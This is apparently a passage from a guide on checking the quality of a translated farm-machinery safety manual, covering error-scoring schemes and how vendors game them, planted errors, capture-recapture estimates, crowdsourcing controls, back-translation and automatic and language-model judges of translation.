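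If a critical error means failure, the vendor has even more reason to argue. It can say that any farmer knows to disconnect the power, so the missing "ei" would not hurt anyone. It can also say that the translator was not to blame because the English was ambiguous, which would make the error neutral and worth no points. Such arguments are sometimes right, but a buyer who knows no Finnish will find it hard to tell when. Honest reviewers also often disagree about severity, so a persistent vendor has a fair chance of finding one who takes its side.

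Disputes can only raise the score, because the vendor contests errors that lowered it but has no reason to mention the ones that the reviewer missed or marked too leniently. Even if every dispute ends in the correct decision, the final score will be too high on average.

The buyer can settle much of this in advance by defining severity in the contract. For the manual, a critical error could be any error that reverses, removes or weakens a safety instruction, whether or not a sensible operator would notice. The reviewer then has to decide what the Finnish means, without guessing what a farmer would do. The buyer can also have a second reviewer, who hasn't seen the score, classify the disputed errors mixed with some undisputed ones.

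### Pass marks that fit past results

One organization told Lommel and colleagues how it had set its pass mark. Its evaluators had marked errors for years but judged by overall impression whether a translation was acceptable. The organization worked out how many errors, on average, separated acceptable translations from unacceptable ones. It then tried several sets of weights until one came close to that threshold, and tested that set on new translations.

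Fitting a pass mark to past verdicts makes sense if those verdicts were good. A pass mark fitted to the European Commission's overly generous marks would have reproduced their leniency in a more precise-looking score. The manufacturer of the hay rake is in a worse position, because its past verdicts may only record which manuals nobody complained about. A vendor that offers to "calibrate the metric to historical performance" may be proposing a pass mark that its own past work already meets.

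The pass mark is also easy to move. In the translation platform Smartling, users can edit the severity weights and the number of acceptable penalty points until they publish the scheme, and the pass marks adjust automatically, according to Smartling's *What is MQM*. The sample with 66 penalty points has 13.2 per 1,000 words. With a pass mark of 90, it fails with a calibrated score of 86.8 if 10 points are acceptable, but passes with 90.6 if 14 are. A buyer who looks only at the score and the pass mark would see an improvement, so the contract should state the acceptable points and the weights, and the buyer should enter them.

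A vendor can also exploit the curve for longer texts by splitting up the work. The curve allows 37 points in a single sample of 50,000 words but about 20 in each sample of 5,000, so a vendor that delivers the manual as ten separate jobs is allowed about 200 points in total. The buyer can prevent this by setting the unit of scoring before the work begins.

### Working for points

A vendor that knows the weights can concentrate on the errors that are easiest to remove. Suppose a draft of the sample has 30 minor errors and one critical error, which total 55 points, and would fail with a score of 98.9. To find the critical error, the vendor has to compare the Finnish with the English sentence by sentence. Removing ten spelling mistakes with a spelling checker takes a few minutes and lowers the total to 45, so the sample passes with the critical error still in it. If the contract gives style no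 weight, the vendor can also save money on style, which is fine if the buyer really doesn't care about it. The vendor has less reason to skip the comparison if any critical error fails the sample or if accuracy has a higher weight.

Reviewers adapt as well. Someone who has scored twenty manuals from the same vendor knows that they usually get about 99.3, and that a 97 leads to a week of emails disputing it. The experiment by Riley and colleagues suggests that there are usually more errors to find, so the reviewer can stop looking after a few minor ones and report the score everyone expects without lying.

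A reviewer who has already decided that the translation is good enough can also make it pass by calling a major error minor if the total is slightly too high. Gladkoff and colleagues suggest that scoring software should show reviewers how close a sample is to the pass mark. This would help an honest reviewer understand the result, but it would also show every reviewer which rating to change. The buyer is better off hiding the running total and the pass mark until the reviewer has submitted the list of errors.

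### What a shared scheme is good for

MQM requires the reviewer to name a sentence, an error type and a severity. Without such a scheme, the reviewer may call the translation poor, the vendor may call it excellent, and the buyer cannot tell who is right. With MQM, the reviewer and vendor may find that they agree "ei" ("not") is missing and disagree only about whether the error is major or critical. The manufacturer can settle that question without knowing Finnish, because it knows how dangerous it is to work on live wiring. For a decision about one manual, the list of errors is more useful than the score.

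Scoring takes time that the reviewer could spend on corrections. *Preliminary Stage* points out that a linguist who only wants to fix the errors can edit the text without labeling them. This is probably better for a buyer who needs one manual and doesn't expect to order another.

Scores become more useful when a buyer orders many translations. If a vendor's penalty points per 1,000 words double over a year, something has probably changed, even if each score is uncertain. The buyer has to keep the weights and the sample length the same, and preferably the reviewers too, or the change may have nothing to do with the vendor.

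When a buyer compares two vendors, each reviewer should score work from both, because a harsh reviewer who scores only the better vendor can make it look worse. It also helps to have both vendors translate the same passage and to show the reviewer the two versions together. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that reviewers marked shared errors inconsistently when they scored translations of the same text separately, and that side-by-side scoring was better at identifying translations of equal quality.

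## Measuring how many errors the reviewers miss

When a reviewer reports no errors in the Finnish manual, the manufacturer cannot tell from the report whether the reviewer read the manual carefully or skimmed it. But it can test the reviewer on errors it already knows about, or have two reviewers check the same pages and compare their lists of errors.

### Planted errors

A *planted error* is a mistake that someone puts into a text on purpose to see whether a check finds it. Oksanen's altered sentence about the tractor's lights is a planted error made to test software. To test a human reviewer, the manufacturer asks a linguist it trusts to put ten errors into a copy of the translation and list them. The reviewer gets this copy without knowing how many errors were planted or where they are. If the reviewer reports seven of the ten, the estimated *detection rate* is 70%.

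The buyer can use the share of planted errors that a reviewer finds to estimate how many real errors the reviewer missed. Suppose a reviewer who found 70% of the planted errors also reports 21 errors that nobody planted. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the pages contained about 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 real errors, and the reviewer missed about nine of them.

Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the rate. At 95% confidence, seven out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. Seventy out of 100 narrows the range to between 60% and 79%, but a reviewer who finds 100 absurd mistakes in 20 pages will guess that they were planted. The buyer can avoid this by spreading the errors over several jobs.

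A trusted linguist can plant ten errors in an hour or two but would need many days to review a 200-page manual, so one linguist can test all the company's Finnish reviewers. The altered copy must never reach the printer, because a planted error such as "may be connected" is as dangerous as the same error made by the translator.

Translation researchers have measured error detection in small groups. Ipsen and Dam studied nine people in *Translation Revision* (2016), and Robert compared 16 professional revisers, who each revised four texts using different procedures. Software engineers have more data, from inspections in which people read code or design documents to find defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review that put the average detection rate at 57%, so a reviewer who finds seven out of ten planted errors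 may be quite good.

### Why planted errors can be easier to find

The translator, and usually a spelling checker and a reviser, missed the real errors in a delivered translation but would have caught some of the planted ones. Planted errors may also clash with the text around them. If the linguist changes the name of a gearbox part in one sentence, it no longer matches the other sentences, whereas a translator who misunderstood the term probably got it wrong throughout.

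A buyer who tries to save money by planting the errors without a linguist will make them even easier to catch. Deleting "ei" from "ei saa olla" ("must not be") leaves grammatical Finnish, but deleting it from "ei tarvitse" ("need not") leaves a verb form that is wrong on its own, so a reviewer would notice the bad grammar without looking at the English.

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* shows how much detection rates can differ between planted and real errors, though for software that checks answers to database questions. The 2026 study found that the checks that relied on judgment instead of fixed rules stopped 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, while the overall score stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system itself produced. The figures for planted errors also overstate how well the checks detected those errors, because the software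 stopped between a third and two fifths of the same answers before anyone altered them.

A translation reviewer could likewise get a perfect score by objecting to every sentence. The test should therefore include sentences that the trusted linguist has confirmed are correct, and the buyer should count how many of those the reviewer reports as errors.

The result also depends on which errors the linguist plants. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the three strongest systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors planted in scientific papers, and almost every system found more as the errors became more obvious. A linguist can raise a reviewer's score by planting easy errors, such as spelling mistakes. For the hay rake manual, the planted errors should resemble the ones the buyer fears, such as a missing "not" or "should" in place of "must".

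Even an accurate detection rate does not show how serious the missed errors are. *Empirical studies of revision*, a survey of research, describes an experiment in which revisers corrected almost 80% of the errors in machine translations. Many of the errors were gross and easy to spot, which raised the rate. The remaining errors were typically ones that would seriously mislead a reader.

A dishonest reviewer can pass the test with help from the vendor. The vendor still has the file it delivered, and a word processor can compare that file with the reviewer's copy and highlight all ten planted errors in seconds. A reviewer who finds every planted error but hardly any real ones may have cheated this way. Blind review makes such cheating harder.

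### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. If half of them do, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The method is called *capture-recapture*, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its use for software defects to 1992.

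For a translation, two reviewers check the same pages separately. Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and six of these are the same:

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 6 | 6 |
| A missed it | 4 | ? |

The buyer wants to know the number in the last cell. B found 6 of the 12 errors A found, which is half. If those errors are no easier or harder for B to find than the others, B found about half of all the errors in the text. B found 10 errors, so the text should contain about 20.

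In general, let *N* be the unknown total, *a* and *b* the numbers that A and B found, and *m* the number that both found. B's detection rate among A's errors is *m* ÷ *a*, and B's detection rate in the whole text is *b* ÷ *N*. Setting the two equal gives:

> *m* ÷ *a* = *b* ÷ *N*, so *N* = *a* × *b* ÷ *m*

If reviewer A finds 12 errors, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 of those are found by both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so an estimated four remain. The same figures give each reviewer's detection rate, 60% for A and 50% for B, without anyone planting errors.

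With so few errors, the estimate is rough. If only five errors had matched, the estimated total would be 24, with seven missed by both reviewers. If seven had matched, it would be about 17, with two missed. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a match, such as when both reviewers object to the same sentence for different reasons. A buyer who doesn't know Finnish can decide this if each reported error comes with the English sentence and an explanation.

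The formula fails if the reviewers have no errors in common, because it then divides by zero. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by Chapman, which avoids this:

> *N* = (*a* + 1) × (*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1

For the two reviewers, it gives 19.4.

### Shared blind spots

Both formulas assume that B is no more likely to find an error that A found than one that A missed. That is rarely true. A missing page is obvious to both reviewers, for example, while both may miss a wrong technical term.

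Suppose the text has 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and each reviewer finds 80% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 16 easy errors and two hard ones, 18 in all. Both reviewers find 0.8 × 0.8 × 20 = 12.8 of the easy errors and 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.2 of the hard ones, so they have 13 in common. The estimated total is 18 × 18 ÷ 13, or about 25. The reviewers have found 23 different errors, so the buyer thinks about two are left when there are 17.

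The estimate is too low because nearly all the matches come from easy errors, which makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are. Errors that neither reviewer could find don't affect the calculation, so the estimate would still be 25 if the text had another 20 of them.

Translation research offers little evidence on how well capture-recapture works, but software engineers have tested it. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors checking a document with 30 defects, 1,000 times for each of 48 combinations of inspectors and defects. When both inspectors were good and all the defects were easy, the median estimate from Chapman's formula was correct. When 20 of the 30 defects were very hard to find, the median estimate for the same inspectors was only 14. They would have found about 12, so the estimate implied that about two remained, when there were actually about 18.

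In *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues used data from actual inspections. They concluded that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more favorable to Chapman's formula because they also looked at the decision it leads to. A low estimate may still be high enough to show that a document needs another inspection, and the formula led to better decisions about reinspection than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

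A buyer can learn more from a bad result, where the reviewers find mostly different errors, than from a good one. If two reviewers of the Finnish manual each find a dozen errors and only two are the same, there are probably many more that neither found. If their lists are nearly identical, they may have found almost everything, or they may both miss the same kinds of errors.

The two reviewers may also have copied from each other. If A sends B a list of 12 errors and B submits the same list, the formula gives 12 × 12 ÷ 12 = 12 errors in total and none unseen. Even an honest second reviewer should not see the first one's list, because keeping an error someone else marked doesn't show that the reviewer would have found it alone. When Riley and colleagues gave reviewers a colleague's error marks, the reviewers left 62% to 67% of the marks unchanged, although they also added more than half as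 many new ones.

Reviewers who divide up the work cause the opposite problem. If A concentrates on numbers and B on terminology, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be far too high.

### Known answers in crowdsourced translation

Buyers who hire anonymous people online know even less about their reviewers than the manufacturer does. They often mix in *known-answer items*, questions they already know the answers to, and discard the work of people who get too many wrong. *Getting Expert Quality from the Crowd for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Federico and Moretti, 2011) used such items as the main control on non-experts who judged machine translations. The non-experts agreed with one another about as well as experts did, and ranked the translation systems in nearly the same order as the experts.

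The method also works for translators. For *Crowdsourcing Translation*, Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk ten cents a sentence to translate 1,792 Urdu sentences into English. The first translations were poor, most likely because workers had pasted the Urdu into a machine translation system. The researchers then showed the sentences as pictures so that workers could not copy the text, and quality improved significantly.

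Professional translations of these sentences already existed, so the researchers could score each worker on a tenth of the text and use that score to choose among the workers' translations of the rest. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with professional versions. The workers' translations averaged 28.1, and professional translations scored 42.4 when compared with each other. Choosing translations by the workers' scores on that tenth raised the BLEU score to 37.8.

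Pictures are a weaker obstacle now that AI models can read them. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspicious speed, neither of which proves that AI wrote an answer. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

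Professional agencies have also copied from translation engines. When Meta ordered the translations for FLORES-101, it forbade the use of these engines, but copying from them was still the most significant problem its automatic checks found. According to *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation*, a sentence counted as copied if its similarity to one engine's output was above 50 on a scale of 100 and more than 20 points higher than its similarity to another's. If over 10% of the sentences failed, the agency had to translate again before any human reviewed the work. Google later compared another collection with its own engine's output, and few languages looked suspicious. But Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *SMOL* that they could not check fluency, because for some languages they had no trusted native speakers outside the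 agency.

Comparing a translation with the output of known engines works only if the translator used one of them and changed little of its output. Detecting machine translation from the text alone is harder. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested whether three leading AI models from 2025 could tell human from machine translations. Without examples to learn from, the models recognized only 14% to 30% of the machine translations into English and wrongly flagged 10% to 32% of the human ones. Detectors trained for the task did better, but were less reliable on output from translation systems not included in their training.

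Known-answer items don't reveal AI use either, because a worker whose AI gets the answers right will pass. A buyer who only wants an accurate page may not mind. AI use matters more when the buyer is paying a reviewer for a second opinion and the translator used the same AI.

### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose two checks each miss 30% of the errors. If they miss errors *independently*, an error that escapes the first has the usual 30% chance of escaping the second, and both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If an error that escapes the first is more likely to escape the second, the buyer gets less for the money:

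| Chance that the second check misses an error the first has missed | Share of errors that both miss | Dangerous errors left, on average, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 9% | 0.9 |
| 60% | 18% | 1.8 |
| 100% (same errors missed) | 30% | 3 |

In the last row, the second check adds nothing. The buyer can measure how much the reviewers' missed errors overlap by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and counting how many both miss.

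In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, so their misses overlapped only partly. The seven errors that all of them missed were omissions. A translation reviewer can compare the translation with the source text, which should make omissions easier to find, but this doesn't help a reviewer who mostly reads the Finnish translation.

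Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same errors. Two linguists who learned their farm vocabulary from the same glossary will both accept its mistakes, and perhaps neither knows how a hay rake works. A Finnish mechanic with good English would probably miss more grammatical errors, but might notice that following an instruction would wreck the gearbox.

People at the same agency share glossaries and instructions, and may discuss difficult sentences. In a language with few translators, one person may even do more than one of the jobs. Partly for this reason, Meta considered having a second agency redo translations that failed, but it found negligible differences in a pilot and left the corrections to the original agency.

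The same translation software can mislead both translator and reviewer. The translator may run the English manual through an engine and edit the output. A reviewer who is short of time may then run the English through the same engine and look for differences. If the engine has misread a sentence, the two versions agree and the mistranslation appears correct. The reviewer might catch the translator's own slips this way, but would miss the engine's errors.

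The manufacturer can also run the English through the common translation engines and compare the output with the translation and the reviewer's suggested corrections. Short, simple sentences will often match by chance. If long passages from both the translator and the reviewer closely resemble the same engine's output, the buyer should find another reviewer.

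## Checks by software: machine back-translation and automatic scores

In Oksanen's study, one desktop computer compared about 63,000 pairs of texts at roughly 0.6 seconds each, or less than eleven hours in total. The hay rake manual in 20 languages has about 66,000 sentences. Software can therefore check every sentence of every version overnight, while a buyer who hires linguists has to choose which pages they will read.

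Some software translates the Finnish back into English, and someone at the company compares the result with the original. The buyer still makes the judgment, but the back-translation may hide an error. Other software compares the two texts itself and produces a score, a list of marked errors or a verdict such as "same meaning". The buyer then has to trust the software's score or verdict.

### Round trips through a translation engine

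The cheapest software check is to paste the Finnish into a free translation engine and read the resulting English. If the same engine also produced the Finnish, researchers call this *round-trip translation*. People have used it since free engines appeared on the web, and *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) showed how badly it could mislead. One engine translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", in which "melharuco" is a bird and "tat" is left untranslated, then translated that back as "tit for tat". In another case, the engine produced quite acceptable Italian for a sentence asking visitors to select a link, but the English back-translation began "Selections this connection".

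Somers also used five free engines to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each and then translate them back. He scored each forward translation and back-translation with BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. The scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.04), and the back-translation often scored higher, especially when the forward translation was poor. An engine that couldn't analyze a sentence translated it word by word, which is easy to reverse. With a second measure, the correlation was 0.61, which Somers still considered too low to be useful. Both measures reward matching words even in a meaningless order, so Somers wanted to repeat the experiment with human ratings.

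The method did better in later studies that Oksanen reviews. When researchers compared meaning instead of words, round-trip scores matched human ratings of whole translation systems well. They remained a weak guide to single sentences, so they are little help to a manufacturer worried about one sentence on wiring.

### Software that compares the two texts

The simplest program of this kind uses fixed rules to list the numbers and units in each English sentence and raise an alert if the Finnish sentence has different ones. Oksanen's version caught every deliberately altered number and unit, and raised alerts on only 0.8% of the unaltered translations. However, it also raised alerts on 38% of harmless edits, such as "N·m" for "Nm". A program like this cannot detect a missing "ei" ("not").

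*Quality estimation* predicts how good a translation is from the source and target texts, without a correct "reference" translation for comparison. Developers usually train a multilingual language model on translations that people have scored. COMET is the best-known family of such tools, though some versions do need a reference translation. A related model, xCOMET, also marks the words it classifies as wrong.

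A single score for overall quality is poorly suited to finding a dangerous error in an otherwise good sentence. In 2021, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where research teams test their systems on the same texts, held a competition for detecting critical errors such as a removed "not". Oksanen reports that the best English–German system scored 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate test that year, even a strong quality estimation model missed removed negations and words replaced by their opposites.

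Many developers now ask a general language model to judge translations instead of training a model specially for the task. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes a deliberately simple example built for that year's WMT. It sends OpenAI's GPT-5.4 up to 20 segments at a time and asks for a score for each, but no list of errors or justification. A buyer then has to choose a threshold below which a segment counts as faulty. Garland and Berger did not know how strict the human evaluators would be, so they preferred a prompt whose results changed little when the threshold moved slightly.

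They also had to prepare for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they were in the same position as the buyer. They took 2,000 segments, treated half as correct, and damaged the other half with punctuation errors, missing or extra words, and untranslated text. They admit that this is "nowhere near equivalent" to real test data. Random damage is probably easier to detect than a plausible mistranslation, and they could not confirm that the undamaged half was correct.

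### Asking questions about the back-translation

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) combines machine back-translation with an automatic comparison. A language model extracts simple facts from the English original, and a second program discards any that the original does not support. The language model then writes questions about the remaining facts and answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. Different answers suggest a translation error.

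For the sentence about the tractor's lights, one question might be "May the electrical supply be connected during fitting?" The answer is "no" according to the original and "yes" according to a faithful back-translation of the altered Finnish. A buyer who sees both answers knows what is wrong and how much it matters, which a score of 0.72 would not show. The method can also produce a score by averaging the similarity between the two answers to each question.

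Ki and colleagues tested the question score on medical translations in which professionals had marked the errors. A program, not a person, used the scores to accept or reject each translation, and the correct decision was to reject any with a major or critical error. One version of the question score led to the correct decision 75.75% of the time, compared with about 60% to 69% for the rival automatic measures. Another version, which measured similarity between answers differently, did so only 64% of the time. The average score also fell only from 0.736 for translations with negligible errors to 0.688 for those with critical ones, so many good and bad translations must have had similar scores.

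The method assumes that a good engine is unlikely to hide errors when it translates back, and that at worst it will add some and make the buyer too cautious. But if the engine restores a "not" that the translation left out, both answers will be "no" and the table will show no error.

### How people decide with these aids

In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for example with a special request to a hotel. A translation engine produced the text, and the participants could reword their English as often as they liked. The screen also showed, at random, a back-translation, suggested paraphrases, highlighting on words that software flagged as doubtful, some combination of these, or nothing. Czech and Estonian speakers later rated the results.

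Back-translation raised participants' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Overall quality averaged 4.24 with back-translation alone and 4.17 with no aid, a difference that was not significant. Participants' confidence correlated only weakly (0.14) with the quality of what they sent.

The participants' revisions suggest one reason. Where the researchers could compare an earlier attempt with the final one, people who had only the back-translation got a final translation that matched their own English better, by 0.33 points, but their English matched the assigned request less well, by 0.24 points. A manufacturer that rewords an instruction until the back-translation reads well could end up with an accurate translation of a slightly different instruction.

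*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. They saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They then went through the sentences again with help. Thirty-five saw a machine back-translation, and thirty saw one of three quality estimation labels indicating how much of the meaning had survived.

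The researchers combined accuracy and confidence in one score, which rewards confident right decisions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the quality labels and from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation, which was not a significant change. But back-translation helped more with the translations that could harm a patient. Bilingual physicians had rated the Chinese version of "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" a high clinical risk. Of the physicians with a back-translation, 91% made the right decision about it, compared with 37% of those with a quality label. For an instruction on taking two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%.

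This is partly because the labels were sometimes wrong. Of nine translations with at least a moderate clinical risk, two had the best label, meant for translations whose meaning was consistent with the original. The back-translation group did worse on the good translations, presumably because awkward English made them reject some. Nearly half of the 28 translations were inadequate, because the researchers had chosen difficult sentences. Needless rejections would matter more in ordinary discharge instructions, where most translations are acceptable.

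In the third study, 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether translated advice about COVID-19 was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, used ten good translations and ten bad ones, with errors that a language model had put in. Participants decided once without help and once with one of four aids:

| Aid | Right decisions with the aid | Right decisions the aid turned into wrong ones |
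|---|---|---|
| Table of questions with answers from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Machine back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Written assessment by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |

Guessing would give about 50%. All the aids except highlighting significantly improved people's decisions. Highlighting probably did poorly because it marked words in a language the participants could not read. The difference between the question table and the back-translation was not significant, and the table itself relied on a machine back-translation.

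The written assessments are more worrying for a buyer. People rated them as helpful as the back-translations and the question tables, yet they led people to abandon a correct decision almost twice as often. The model that wrote them, Llama 3 70B, is now old, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. But people who can't read Spanish would still have no way to tell when a well-written assessment was wrong.

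In all three studies, people judged a few dozen short texts, not the 3,300 or so sentences of a manual. Participants in the Spanish study were generally better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones, but the manufacturer most needs to spot the bad ones.

### 5,332 errors in farm machinery manuals

Oksanen's experiment, published in October 2026, comes closest to the manufacturer's problem. It used real manuals from the Kverneland Group to test whether a small language model is more useful as a back-translator or as a checker that compares the original with the translation. Oksanen used ten manuals for training and two for testing, one for rotary rakes and one for seed drills. The test translations, in 24 languages, contained 5,332 planted errors, each in a separate passage. The errors were changed numbers, changed units, words replaced by their opposites, "must" weakened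 to "should" or "may", missing negations and missing conditions such as "after cleaning".

Both workflows began with EuroLLM-1.7B-Instruct, an open model for European languages. Oksanen then *fine-tuned* it, which means training it further on specialized material. Oksanen trained the back-translator on 198,030 pairs of texts to turn each language version into the English of the manual, and the checker on 17,295 examples, about half of which contained a planted error. For each example, the checker had to output "Same meaning." or "Check:" followed by a description of the difference. Each training run took at most about two and a half hours on a single desktop machine, so a manufacturer could afford to copy the method.

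By the usual measure, the fine-tuned back-translator was a success. Its COMET score, which compared its output with the English manual, rose from 80.0 to 84.9. But it made far fewer of the planted errors visible:

| Planted error | Back-translator before | Back-translator after | Checker before | Checker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | 97% | 93% | 26% | 85% |
| Changed unit | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
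| Opposite word | 70% | 60% | 17% | 93% |
| Weakened obligation | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Missing negation | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| All five types | 87% | 67% | 22% | 90% |

The table does not cover missing conditions because the automatic method for deciding whether a back-translation showed them was unreliable. For the other error types, a program counted an error as detected if the altered number or word appeared in the English back-translation. A buyer comparing the texts by eye would overlook some of these errors, so the figures for back-translation are probably too favorable.

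One Estonian translation said that used oil "should" be collected, where the source text said "must". The fine-tuned back-translator produced "Used oil must be collected and sent to a disposal company", which hid the error. Oksanen also read 117 back-translations without knowing which version of the model had produced each one. The weakened obligation was visible in all nine examples from the original model and in none of the nine from the fine-tuned one.

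An AI judge would not have helped the buyer. Oksanen used Clef, a model that chooses between fixed answers, to judge whether each back-translation meant the same as the English original. Clef marked most pairs of "must" and "should" as equivalent, and its results indicated that fine-tuning had done almost no damage.

### Why training hid the errors

Training rewarded the back-translator for reproducing the English manual. Each English sentence was the correct answer for translations from about 20 languages, so the model saw it repeatedly and could almost memorize it. Manufacturers also reuse text, and 69% and 42% of the passages in the two test manuals appeared word for word in the training manuals. After fine-tuning, 21% of the back-translations were exact copies of the English original, up from 1%.

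Memorization explains only part of the drop, because detection of weakened obligations also fell, from 94% to 42%, on passages unlike anything in the training manuals. The model had apparently also learned from its training pairs to write "must" in English instructions whatever the translation said. A translator may render "must be checked" as "check", and in 40% of the pairs with "must" in the English, a faithful back-translation of the other version would not contain "must".

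COMET could not reveal this, because it gives higher scores to back-translations that resemble the English original. One that restores a lost "must" therefore scores higher than one that faithfully shows "should". On new text, the COMET score barely rose (from 76.9 to 77.6), while the share of back-translations that Clef judged to have the same meaning as the English fell from 80.5% to 67.8%. A manufacturer that chose its back-translator by COMET score would have picked the one that concealed more errors.

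The checker's training rewarded it for reporting differences, which probably explains much of its improvement. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because the two versions also learned from different data. The word errors used for training and for testing came from different language models, so the checker had not merely learned to detect one model's errors. With numbers and units, it depended more on having seen the same kind of change before. It never detected "Nm" changed to "N", and it caught only 4% to 55% of the numbers that were ten times too small. Adding the simple rule check for numbers and units raised detection across the five types to 97%.

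### Alerts on real translations

The fine-tuned checker also flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages. Oksanen, who reads Finnish, found a real difference in only one, a missing "whenever possible". Ten alerts came from the ordinary Finnish word "tulee", which expresses an obligation but was treated by the checker as "should". In the other nine, the checker reported a missing negation where the translator had phrased the instruction positively.

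At that rate, the checker would flag about 130 sentences in the hay rake manual, nearly all of them wrongly. A Finnish linguist could check those sentences, about 2,000 words, in less than half the time needed for the 5,000-word sample discussed earlier, which contains one dangerous error on average. If the checker's 90% detection rate held for real errors, the linguist would find nine dangerous errors by checking the flagged sentences.

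That condition is far from certain. Oksanen tested the checker on planted errors, and translators' own mistakes may be harder to detect. Both test manuals covered types of machine that were also in the training manuals, and all the manuals came from one manufacturer. The model was tiny by current standards, and Oksanen did not compare it with a large general model or a standard quality estimation tool. The checker also learned to judge whether meanings match from the manufacturer's existing translations, so a wrong term used throughout the old manuals could pass as correct.

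A buyer without a Finnish linguist would have to ask the vendor about each alert and would probably soon stop, as with the needless queries that a back-translation raises.

### AI judges compared with human reviewers

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports that large language models were good at ranking whole translation systems but did worse on single segments than older measures that used a reference translation. Detecting specific errors without missing many or raising too many false alarms remained difficult.

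Language models were ahead on both counts a year later. WMT (2026) set out to rank automatic judges by how well their scores correlated with those of human evaluators, who rated several translations of a text together. The Tencent Hunyuan Team (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, reproduces the results for eight main language directions and adds its own judge, TransRubric, which lists errors by type and severity before giving a score. These are some of the figures, where 1 would be perfect:

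| Automatic judge | Needs a reference translation | Agreement on single segments | Agreement on ranking systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransRubric, using Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| chrF, which counts shared strings of letters | Yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET XXL | Yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi22 | No | 0.426 | 0.724 |

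The buyer of a manual has no reference translation, so the most relevant comparison is between the language models and COMETKiwi22, a 2022 tool that estimates quality without one. The gap between them is large, but Gemini did almost as well without Tencent's elaborate scheme as with it.

This ranking cannot show that a judge is better than the human evaluators, because it uses their scores as the standard. Tencent made a more direct comparison with ten professional annotators who had studied English. The annotators and TransRubric, this time running on two Chinese models, scored 651 translations between Chinese and English. English translation experts then revised the annotators' scores to produce a standard. In picking the better of two translations, TransRubric agreed with the standard 59.9% of the time. The ten annotators averaged 54.7%, and the best reached 61.3%. TransRubric beat seven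 of them, even though a standard based on their own scores should have favored them.

So the best automatic judges now seem about as good at this task as a fairly good annotator. But neither is very good at it, since tossing a coin would be right about half the time. The translations may have been so close in quality that anyone would find the choice hard. Ten runs of TransRubric on the same translation also varied much less than the ten people's scores did (a standard deviation of 3.3 points, against 15.6). That is partly because each human score came from a different person, while all the TransRubric scores came from the same system. If it overlooks an error such as a missing "ei" in one run, it may well do so in the others.

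### Raising the score without improving the translation

A vendor that knows which software the buyer uses can run it first. If the checker flags every "tulee", the vendor can replace the word with "täytyy" ("must") throughout the manual. The alerts stop, but the Finnish becomes a little stiffer and the real errors remain. If the buyer uses machine back-translation, the vendor can reword the translation until the resulting English looks right, much as Zouhar's participants reworded the source text.

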